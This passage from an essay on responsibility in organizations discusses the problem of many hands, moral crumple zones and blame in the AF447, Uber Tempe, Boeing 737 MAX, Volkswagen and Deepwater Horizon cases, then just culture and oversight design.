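| Nobody could know the whole project | Engineers should try to find out what they need to know, and still have to explain what happened |
| Technology is neutral | Good engineers design against foreseeable misuse |

Davis says that all seven arguments assume that the facts settle who is responsible and that nobody can choose to take responsibility. He uses the example of a careful driver who hits a cat that runs out from between parked cars. The driver is not at fault but should still stop and see whether anything can be done. Engineers likewise accept a duty to investigate failures their work may have caused, report what they find and keep the failures from happening again, even if nobody deserves blame.

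Davis illustrates this with the Therac-25, whose manufacturer eventually issued a detailed analysis of the overdoses. The example is awkward because poor follow-up of accident reports helped cause the harm. Davis also relies on codes of ethics, which are better evidence of what engineers have promised than of what they do, as Ray DeGiorgio's denial about the ignition switch suggests.

Davis asks why blame should matter so much when engineers could be fixing the machine, but he does not show that someone is always to blame. A person who believes in responsibility voids could agree with him and still hold that no individual deserves blame for the rocket's explosion. Even then, the engineers on the launch board would have to explain their votes and find out why the seals leaked.

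Davis also cites President Truman's "The buck stops here" as an example of taking responsibility without knowing exactly how one contributed. Thompson distrusts such announcements, but his view is compatible with Davis's if taking responsibility commits the leader to an investigation instead of ending one. A chief executive who accepts full responsibility and then refuses to let anyone examine the files has not done what Davis asks of engineers.

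### When the harm seems greater than the faults

Thompson thinks a difficulty remains even after investigators have identified everyone at fault. Suppose that at a refinery, a technician skips a check, a buyer accepts a cheaper valve and a manager shortens a test by a day. The refinery explodes and kills 40 people. All three employees did something wrong, but nothing that seems nearly as bad as killing 40 people. Thompson argues that in disasters such as large oil spills, the harm exceeds even the sum of what the individuals did.

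Faults and deaths have no common unit, so this "sum" is hard to interpret. The mismatch between fault and harm also occurs outside organizations. A driver who looks at a phone for two seconds may kill a child or hit nothing. Still, many people feel after a large disaster that a list of small individual faults leaves something out.

One reply is that the organization is responsible for the rest of the harm. This fits Pettit's launch board well, because the board made a decision that none of its members supported. It fits General Motors less well, because much of the delay there came from people failing to decide anything. Punishing the company can still be useful, and Thompson thinks it makes sense whether or not an organization is a moral agent. But blaming the organization for the rest of the harm does not explain what it did wrong beyond what its members did.

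Another reply is that the rest is bad luck. At the refinery, the skipped check might have mattered only because the cheaper valve failed on the same afternoon. The technician is to blame for skipping the check, but had no control over the valve. On this view, no blame is missing, because the size of a disaster is a poor measure of how badly anyone behaved. This is persuasive for a rare coincidence, but much less so if the organization keeps taking the same risk. If every shuttle flight carried the 2% risk that statisticians gave as a minimum for Challenger at 60°F, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in 50 flights would be about 64%, although luck would largely determine which crew died.

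Thompson's own reply is that people who have the knowledge and power to change a dangerous structure but leave it alone can be responsible even for large-scale harm. On the launch board, this could include whoever kept the rule of voting condition by condition after learning what it could do. Leaving a rule unchanged may still seem a small fault compared with an explosion, but the mismatch shrinks if the person could foresee the scale of the harm. A manager who knows that a launch procedure will probably kill a crew within 50 flights, and keeps using it, has done something much worse than neglect paperwork. Thompson's reply doesn't cover harm that nobody with the power to change the structure could have foreseen, which is better explained as bad luck.

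## Why does blame fall on operators and junior staff?

When a dangerous structure fails, the people who could have changed it often escape blame. Blame tends to fall on whoever was at the controls, or on an employee whose name is on the relevant e-mails. Not all of these people did something wrong.

### The moral crumple zone

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes the term from cars, whose front ends fold up in a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, blaming the human protects the technology's reputation.

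Aviation is one of her main examples. Autopilots do most of the flying, so pilots get less practice flying by hand, but the rules about responsibility have stayed the same. A US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. Regulators also treat an autopilot as having worked correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. When the automation disconnects in an emergency, the pilots take the last actions before the crash, and under these rules they may be the only part of the system that can be found to have failed.

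Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the computers no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. In a stall, the wings lose lift because the aircraft is flying too slowly with its nose too high. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down.

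The wings should have met the air at an angle of about 3 degrees, but the angle eventually reached 41. The computer treated such an extreme reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Neither pilot could feel the other's inputs through the controls. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

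American news outlets led with the pilots' confusion. In the story that Elish quotes, CNN reported only in the second half that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to react, so someone in a moral crumple zone can still be at fault. Her evidence comes from a few famous accidents, which cannot show how common the pattern is. She gives the Therac-25 overdoses as a counterexample, because a newspaper headline blamed the computer. Those accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are probably most exposed to blame in the first days after an accident, when everyone can see what they did and few people know how the system was designed.

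### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

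The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at various times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

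The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in emergencies, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The driver received no alert during that second. If the car then could not avoid a collision within the braking limits Uber had set, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

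Police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, full braking would have stopped it in about 21 metres. It was roughly 22 metres from her when the software detected the emergency. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

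Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

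Uber had given Vasquez the job of monitoring an automated car, which people do badly. The NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed video of its drivers, though it could have. The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

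Within days of the crash, the police chief in Tempe told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and prosecutors charged nobody else at Uber. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

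Vasquez did something wrong, because her job was to watch the road and she could have done it. But she had much less time to think about the danger than the people who removed the second operator and chose to rely on the remaining one for emergency braking.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes had a better excuse. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual.

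Much of the early discussion was about the pilots. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, said in April 2019 that crews had not completely followed the company's procedures in some cases. Sam Graves, a US congressman, suggested that American-trained pilots would have coped. This had some basis, since another Lion Air crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft the day before the crash and landed safely, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. But the Ethiopian crew switched off the motor that moved the tail's stabilizer, as Boeing advised, and then could not move the stabilizer by hand at such a high speed.

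People at Boeing had known much more than the pilots did. According to a 2020 report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS in 2012, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an e-mail whether the failure of one sensor would make MCAS unsafe. In 2016 the company extended the software to lower speeds and let it move the stabilizer about four times as far. Managers had a commercial reason to present the changes as minor, because Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

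Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, dealt with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that decided how much training pilots would need. The group had agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual when it believed the software worked only in rare high-speed situations. In November 2016, after MCAS behaved wildly in a simulator, Forkner wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

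Prosecutors charged him with fraud in 2021, arguing that he had kept the change from the FAA. His lawyers replied that Boeing's engineers had not told him about it, that he had blamed the simulator, and that the government was making him a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in March 2022 after less than two hours of deliberation. Leff and Yamat, in *Crash victims' families prepare to make what could be their final plea*, describe him as the only person charged with a crime in connection with the crashes.

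Forkner's trial was about what he had told the FAA, so even a conviction would have left open who was to blame for a design that depended on one sensor. His acquittal also does not prove that he behaved well. Others at Boeing had told a different group at the FAA, the one that judged airworthiness, about the expansion of MCAS, so some of the regulator's ignorance came from structural secrecy within the agency.

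The case against Boeing ended without a trial. According to a federal appeals court ruling, *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (5th Cir. 2026), the Justice Department charged the company in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA. The department deferred the prosecution the same day under an agreement stating that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct.

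In 2024 the Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In May 2025 the two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement under which Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant and would not have an independent monitor. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit the company entirely, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

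O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he thought he had no authority to refuse. The Daily Record's *US appeals court upholds decision to dismiss Boeing criminal case* (2026) quotes his view that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge, ruling that the victims' rights law gave it no power to review whether the dismissal was in the public interest. In 2023 the court had called their challenge to the 2021 agreement premature. It now held that challenge moot because Boeing had since broken the agreement. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), the families' lawyer objected that the court had first treated the challenge as too early and then as too late.

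The court refused to rehear the case in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). As of 1 September, payments were about to start from a $444.5 million fund set up under the 2025 agreement (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*). Divided equally, that would be about $1.3 million for each person who died. Boeing has thus accepted a good deal of liability, but no court has decided which people at the company deserve blame for the design.

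Even the Fifth Circuit's summary focuses on the pilots, attributing the crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes" to MCAS. The pilots were unfamiliar with MCAS because Boeing had not told them about it. The summary also does not mention that MCAS relied on a single sensor.

### Volkswagen's engineers knew

Convicted employees are not always scapegoats. From 2006, engineers at Volkswagen developed software that detected when a diesel car was being tested for emissions and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that US law allowed. About 11 million cars had the software.

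James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, pleaded guilty in the United States. He had helped to design the software that cheated emissions tests after he and his colleagues realised that the engine could not meet American limits in the way they wanted. Oliver Schmidt, a manager who dealt with US regulators, pleaded guilty to his part in deceiving them. Both men knew about the deception, which required their active help.

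| Person | Position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| James Liang | Engineer | 40 months in prison (US, 2017) |
| Oliver Schmidt | Manager for US environmental compliance | Seven years in prison (US, 2017) |
| Jens Hadler | Head of diesel engine development | Four and a half years in prison (Braunschweig, 2025) |
| Hanno Jelden | Head of drive electronics | Two years and seven months in prison (Braunschweig, 2025) |
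| Heinz-Jakob Neusser | Board member for development at the VW brand | 15 months, suspended (Braunschweig, 2025) |
| Rupert Stadler | Chief executive of Audi, a VW subsidiary | 21 months, suspended, and €1.1 million (Munich, 2023) |
| Martin Winterkorn | Chief executive of the whole group | Trial opened in September 2024 and stopped because of his health |

The Braunschweig court convicted four men on 26 May 2025, and the fourth also received a suspended sentence. The verdicts were open to appeal. Winterkorn has denied wrongdoing, but he agreed in 2021 to pay the company €11.2 million in a civil settlement.

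The more senior men on the list mostly fared better, but this does not prove favouritism. Stadler confessed as part of a deal, and he was charged with letting Audi go on selling cars after the scandal broke, not with designing the software. Geography also mattered, because Liang lived in California and the FBI arrested Schmidt at Miami airport, while Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

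Prosecutors find it easier to prove what junior staff knew, because engineers write the code and the e-mails. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, prosecutors brought the most serious individual charges against two supervisors on the rig. Structural secrecy can protect executives in court even if they designed the reporting lines that kept them uninformed.

Companies have a motive to place blame at the lowest plausible level. In October 2015 Michael Horn, the head of Volkswagen's American business, told Congress that a couple of software engineers were responsible for the company's emissions cheating. His account was incomplete, since department heads and a member of the Volkswagen brand's board were later convicted. A company whose software causes harm might now blame a "rogue" AI agent in much the same way.

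### Do people really blame the human more?

Experiments can test whether people are biased against human operators by keeping the mistake the same whether a human or a machine makes it. Headlines and prosecutions can't settle the question, because the humans in those cases often did make mistakes. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues asked people to assign blame for imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver, who steered, and a secondary driver, who could step in. Either driver could be a human or a machine.

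In some stories the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver wrongly intervened. Participants blamed the secondary driver more, whether human or machine, because only that driver had made a mistake. In other stories, as in the Tempe crash, the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene, so both had made mistakes. When a human and a machine shared control in these cases, participants blamed the machine less.

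For *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers and colleagues asked people to divide responsibility for crashes among the driver, the car and its manufacturer. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still mostly blamed the driver. This suggests that explaining automation complacency to a jury might not protect someone like Vasquez.

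The bias seems to reverse when no human is supervising. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Matija Franklin, Edmond Awad and David Lagnado compared automated cars with human drivers who made the same mistakes. In both studies, people blamed the automated cars more, even in situations that were harder for a machine than for a person. In *Public perception and autonomous vehicle liability* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with more than 5,000 participants, describing accidents that were another driver's fault. Participants held the maker of an automated car more liable than the maker or driver of an ordinary one.

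These results are reasonably consistent. People are harsh on machines that act alone, but a human who is nominally in charge takes much of the blame away from the machine. That supports Elish's account, and it gives a company a reason to keep a human in the driver's seat even if the human cannot do much. The participants only read short stories, though. In August 2025, a Miami jury that had heard weeks of evidence about a fatal crash assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver, who had reached for a dropped phone while using Tesla's Autopilot, and 33% to Tesla.

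### Telling a scapegoat from a wrongdoer

People often argue about whether someone like Vasquez is a wrongdoer or a scapegoat, as if she could not be both. It is better to judge her own conduct before comparing her with anyone else. Three questions, based on the usual conditions for blame, cover most cases:

1. Did the person know, or have good reason to know, that they were creating a danger?
2. Did they have the time, information and authority to do something else?
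3. Would a careful person in the same job, with the same training and equipment, have done better?

If all three answers are "yes", the person did wrong. That person is also a scapegoat if others who knew more about the danger, or had more control over it, avoided having to answer the same three questions. The table gives a judgment on each case, based on the evidence above.

| Who got the blame | Did they do wrong? | Are they scapegoats? |
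|---|---|---|
| Pilots of Air France 447 | Doubtful. They made a basic error, but with little practice and misleading warnings | Yes in the early headlines, less so in the official report, which also covered training and design |
| Rafaela Vasquez | Yes. She could have watched the road and knew that she should | Yes. Nobody had to answer in court for removing the second operator |
| Pilots of the 737 MAX | Largely no. Boeing had not told them about the software | Yes. Boeing knew far more about MCAS than they did |
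| Mark Forkner | Not proven. It depends on what he understood in 2016 | Yes. No one faced trial over the single sensor |
| James Liang | Yes. He knowingly helped to build the deception | In part. Courts later convicted people above him, but Winterkorn's trial stopped |

A scapegoat can still be at fault, so Vasquez's guilty plea can be fair even though the overall result was not. A junior employee's conviction also does not prove that executives are guilty. Somebody still has to ask them the three questions, but they may have good answers.

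Investigators need records of design decisions, staffing cuts and warnings to judge whether a company was at fault, and they seldom have those records in the first week. After a crash, for example, a police chief who has seen only the video from inside the car can say whether the driver was looking at the road, but not yet whether the company was at fault.

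## After a failure, should an inquiry name individuals or redesign the organization?

Investigators can often learn from records who approved a design, but often only the people involved can explain why they approved it. They have little reason to explain honestly if they could lose their jobs over the answer. The main argument for inquiries without blame is that when an organization punishes mistakes, people report fewer of them, so the organization is more likely to repeat them. The main argument against such inquiries is that investigators may not discover what needs to change if they avoid asking who made each decision.

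### What people report when reporting is safe

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. That October, a United Airlines crew had come close to making the same mistake. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, United had shared that incident only within the company.

The FAA set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975. It soon handed the reports to NASA, which could promise anonymity more credibly because it does not enforce aviation rules. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a form describing what went wrong. NASA's analysts may phone for more detail. They then return the strip that carries the person's name and keep no copy.

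The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the protection people get in return for reporting. The FAA does not use the report as evidence against anyone. If the agency learns of the violation another way, it can still record the violation. But it waives any fine or licence suspension if the person reported within 10 days, did not break the rule deliberately and had no violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence.

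People do use the system. NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year, it had received more than two million reports and sent out 7,436 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. In an interview with the business aviation trade association (NBAA, 2012), the programme's director credited the reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight.

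These figures show that people will admit mistakes if they are protected, but they don't show how many accidents the reports have prevented. NASA has no authority to correct the hazards reported to it. Because the waiver excludes accidents, the system is better evidence about how to detect dangers early than about how to investigate disasters.

Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations at Harvard, found related evidence by accident. In a 1996 paper, she compared medication errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals, expecting the better-led units to have fewer. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of the paper, reports that she found the opposite. Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days and were higher where staff thought more highly of their nurse manager's coaching. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

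Edmondson suspected that the better-led units were more willing to report mistakes, and were not making more of them. Two other results support her. The correlation was 0.79 for errors that investigators learned of only because staff volunteered them, but 0.31 for errors that also appeared in patients' charts, which is too weak to mean much with eight units. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and his ranking largely matched the error rates. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) quotes a nurse from one of the punitive units: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

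Edmondson studied only eight units and acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from those investigators detected. But her result is a good reason to distrust low error counts, since a hospital director who rewards the unit with the fewest reported mistakes may be rewarding the manager whom nurses fear most.

Even staff who are safe from punishment will not report every error. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites a comparison at a Boston hospital in which independent reviewers found about 1,000 errors for every one that staff reported. Fear cannot explain all of this gap, because people often don't notice their own mistakes. An organization therefore needs reviewers who look for errors as well as staff who feel able to admit them.

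### Where a just culture draws the line

No organization can promise never to punish anyone, because that would protect a surgeon who operates drunk. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason described a compromise called a just culture, in which people can report honest mistakes without fear, but everyone understands that some conduct remains unacceptable.

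Reason's test begins with whether the person meant to cause harm. If not, the next question is whether they knowingly broke a clear and workable safety rule. Someone who did may have been reckless, which means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk. If nobody could have followed the rule and still done the job, the rule is the problem. For unintended mistakes, Reason used a substitution test, asking whether a colleague with the same training would have done the same thing in that situation. If so, there is little point in blaming the individual.

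Many hospitals use a version by David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, which sorts conduct into three groups. A nurse who picks up the wrong one of two similar bags needs support, and the hospital should change the labels. A nurse who skips the barcode scan because the scanner is slow needs coaching, and probably a faster scanner. A nurse who switches off a patient's alarm to sleep deserves punishment. The FAA is stricter, since a pilot who deliberately skips a required check loses the waiver even if he thought it was harmless.

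Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, argued in *Just Culture* (2007) that who draws the line matters more than where it is. The nurse who skipped the scan may look careless if the patient recovers and reckless if the patient dies. If a manager or prosecutor decides only after learning the outcome, staff cannot predict how they will be judged and may stop reporting. Dekker wanted organizations to settle in advance who would make that judgment.

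Aveling, Parker and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *What is the role of individual accountability in patient safety?*, made a different objection after observing five hospitals. They thought such rule-based tests treat people as isolated individuals, although much of what staff do depends on those around them. Some surgeons think hospitals already emphasize systems too much. *Current challenges and future perspectives for patient safety in surgery* argues that this emphasis has reached its limits and that doctors need to hold themselves accountable. It gives the example of hand hygiene, for which international estimates of compliance are as low as 5% to 30%, even though a hospital can supply the training, the signs and the sanitizer.

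Hand hygiene is a hard case for the substitution test because, if most colleagues also skip it, the test excuses everyone. The test would similarly have excused most of the people who accepted O-ring damage before Challenger. Punishing one person for a normal practice is unfair, but somebody usually had the authority to change that practice. Applying the test only to the person at the bedside or the controls will miss whoever had that authority.

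### Knowing who decided

The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 went much further in avoiding blame than a just culture requires. It said it had not aimed to assign individual blame, and it declined to judge the people who had made the key decisions. Thompson thinks this weakened its recommendations. The most prominent cause it identified was a "failure of imagination", which suggests only that everyone should be more imaginative. It also wrote that "information was not shared", without saying clearly who should have shared it. From these findings, a reader could not tell which job to change to prevent another such failure.

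One of Thompson's examples is Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism adviser. Clarke had regular, direct access to President Clinton but less to President Bush, and he accused Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, of not taking the terrorist threat seriously. If Rice neglected good warnings, a more attentive person in her job might have acted on them, but if Clarke's office had too little access, his successor would face the same obstacle whoever had Rice's job. An inquiry can't distinguish these explanations until it finds out who decided what.

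Thompson distinguishes identifying who was responsible from naming them in public. Investigators can learn which official ignored a warning and why, then recommend a change to that official's role without publishing a name. Similarly, analysts in NASA's reporting system can speak to a pilot before they delete the pilot's identity. Thompson concedes that this is harder with senior officials, because everyone knows who the national security adviser is.

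The 9/11 Commission had a practical reason for not naming individuals. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have "blown the commission apart". The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the banking collapse of 2007 and 2008, tried harder to identify those responsible and split along party lines. Its minority complained that the majority had blamed too many people: "When everything is important, nothing is." Thompson proposes appointing experts and citizens instead of party politicians, which would reduce the risk of a partisan split but not remove it.

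It seems reasonable to publish the names of senior officials and of anyone who was reckless, and to withhold those of junior staff who made honest mistakes. The public has a strong interest in how senior officials use their authority, and journalists will usually identify them anyway. Naming a junior employee adds little to the recommendations and may discourage others from talking to investigators. The families of the 9/11 victims wanted officials fired, disciplined or at least shamed. Their demand is legitimate, but an employer or a court can deal with it separately.

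### Responsibility for the design

Thompson calls his alternative design responsibility, meaning responsibility for an organization's structure as distinct from a particular outcome. In practice it involves four steps:

1. Investigators establish who made which decisions and what else those people could realistically have done. This separates individual errors from structural defects.
2. The organization changes the defective roles and specifies who will make each decision in future, with the information and independence to make it well.
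3. It appoints particular people to monitor the structure and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this, everyone will know whom to blame, even if many hands contribute to the next disaster.
4. It makes sure that these overseers are independent and knowledgeable.

The last step deals with the two usual excuses. Independent overseers cannot easily plead compulsion, and knowledgeable ones cannot easily plead ignorance.

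Overseers should be both expert and independent, but these aims conflict. Much of the useful knowledge about an organization comes from working there and from friends who still do, and both make an overseer less independent. An outsider is freer to criticise but may not know what to look for. NASA had this difficulty with Starliner. Thompson suggests adding people with a different perspective, so that no single body has to be both expert and detached, though he does not claim that this removes the conflict.

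### Deepwater Horizon

After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in April 2010, President Obama appointed a commission made up mostly of independent experts. It traced the blowout to "a series of identifiable mistakes" by BP, by Halliburton, which cemented the well, and by Transocean, which supplied the rig. Under Thompson's first step, each mistake raises one question about people and another about structure, as the table illustrates.

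| What went wrong | Question about people | Question about structure |
|---|---|---|
| BP managers approved riskier pipes and casings than the company's own standards required | Did they understand the risk? | Could people under pressure to save money approve exceptions? |
| Supervisors misread the last pressure test | Should they have doubted the explanation they accepted? | Why was there no standard procedure for the test? |
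| Transocean skipped a certification that might have revealed faulty equipment | Who decided to skip it? | Why could the rig keep drilling without it? |
| Workers did not know who was in charge when the rig exploded | Did anyone fail to take command? | Why did the rules leave this unclear? |
| The regulator granted many exceptions | Which officials granted them? | Why did the same agency promote drilling? |

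Criminal prosecutors concentrated on the pressure test. The crew had lowered the pressure in the well to see whether the cement would hold back the oil and gas. The pressure rose again, a sign of a leak, but BP's two supervisors on the rig, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, accepted an explanation that the reading was harmless. The commission found that BP and Transocean had no internal procedure for interpreting this test and had not formally trained their staff in it.

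In 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to 11 counts of manslaughter and admitted that the two supervisors' negligence had caused the deaths. Prosecutors also charged both men with manslaughter. The courts threw out half of those charges because the law covered only people who run ships, and the supervisors were drilling a well. Prosecutors dropped the rest in December 2015. Vidrine pleaded guilty to a pollution misdemeanour and received ten months' probation, and a jury acquitted Kaluza of the same offence in February 2016. No court convicted either man of the manslaughter that BP had attributed to their negligence. Convicting them would not have answered the questions in the last column of the table.

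The most important structural defect was in the government, where the Minerals Management Service had to both encourage offshore drilling and police its safety. Some of the agency's failures were corruption. AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026) cites a 2008 report by the Interior Department's inspector general, who found that agency employees had accepted gifts from energy companies and had sex with the companies' employees. But Thompson argues that even honest officials would probably have let the promotion of drilling overshadow its regulation. In 2011 the government replaced the agency with the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which handled safety. A third office collected the revenue.

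Thompson approved of the split but thought it was not enough, because safety regulators still came from the same background as the people they regulated. He endorsed the commission's proposal for a citizens' advisory council, like the one Alaska gained after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. Under an earlier federal panel's model, the council would have 10 to 20 members, including local residents, and government officials could attend but not vote.

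The split lasted 15 years, until Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order on 10 July 2026 reuniting the two bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration. The National Ocean Industries Association, which represents offshore companies, had complained that two overlapping agencies caused inconsistencies and delays. Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that people who had investigated the regulators around the time of the spill warned that the merger could harm safety and environmental oversight.

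According to Mondaq's *Establishment Of The Marine Minerals Administration*, the order keeps all existing regulations in force. It gives the new agency's director nine months to settle its structure and a year to report on expanding safety inspections. This makes one identifiable person responsible for the design, as Thompson recommends. But the acting director, Matthew Giacona, is also the acting head of the leasing bureau, so he is not independent in Thompson's sense.

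It is too early to tell whether the merger has made drilling less safe. gCaptain's *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules* reports that in August the new agency proposed loosening some safety requirements for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. The department says the changes would preserve the necessary safeguards. Two separate bureaus might have made the same proposal, since both answered to an Interior Secretary who wanted more drilling. Splitting an agency protects its safety staff from pressure by colleagues with a conflicting task, but not from pressure by a superior they share.

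### Who oversees the overseers?

The two bureaus were an example of what Thompson calls horizontal oversight, in which bodies have different tasks and neither supervises the other. Such bodies may contradict each other, so he recommends regular joint meetings and a rule for which one prevails when they conflict. In vertical oversight, a higher body supervises a lower one. The higher body can settle disputes, but it may just repeat the lower one's work, and somebody then has to supervise it, and so on without end.

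*Interior watchdog clears official over agency work* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the Interior Department's inspector general recently cleared an official over work that involved his former employer in the oil industry. The inspector general's office was under scrutiny because it now included a political appointee. Its former leader said the outcome "seems legitimate", which is reassuring, but the public had to rely on a former leader's opinion of the current office.

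Thompson thinks vertical oversight can work if the higher body has a different and narrower task than the body it oversees. Before the financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, so an agency that gave honest low ratings risked losing customers. In 2010 the US Senate approved an independent board that would assign an agency to each new security, but Congress dropped the idea from the final law. The board would only have chosen agencies, based on their competence and record, without rating securities or checking individual ratings. Its members would have been easy to identify if they chose badly. Someone would still have had to oversee the board, but checking whether it had chosen good agencies is a much smaller job than rating every security again.

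All of these proposals add people, which is an odd remedy for a problem of many hands. Thompson replies that oversight would be the added people's only task and that they would have no conflicting interests, but they may still relax because they know someone else is checking.

Suppose one inspector catches 80% of dangerous faults. Two inspectors who work independently and just as carefully would catch 96%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 50%, together they would catch 75%, fewer than one careful inspector would. Adding a second inspector helps only if each still catches more than about 55%.

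Edmondson's paper opens with such a case. After a heart operation, a patient received lidocaine, which steadies the heartbeat, instead of heparin, which prevents blood clots. At least six health professionals had been responsible for the patient's care before an evening nurse noticed the wrong bag. A seventh person with the same duties might not have helped much. A pharmacist whose only task was to check each bag against the prescription and sign for it would have found it harder to assume that someone else had looked.

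## Do named accountable executives make organizations safer?

An accountable executive is a named senior person whom rules hold answerable for a defined area of an organization's work. A pharmacist who has to sign for every bag finds it hard to assume that someone else has checked it. British regulators apply a similar idea to bank executives. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in March 2016, a bank has to name the senior person responsible for each important part of its work. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can fine that person for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

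### How the British regime works

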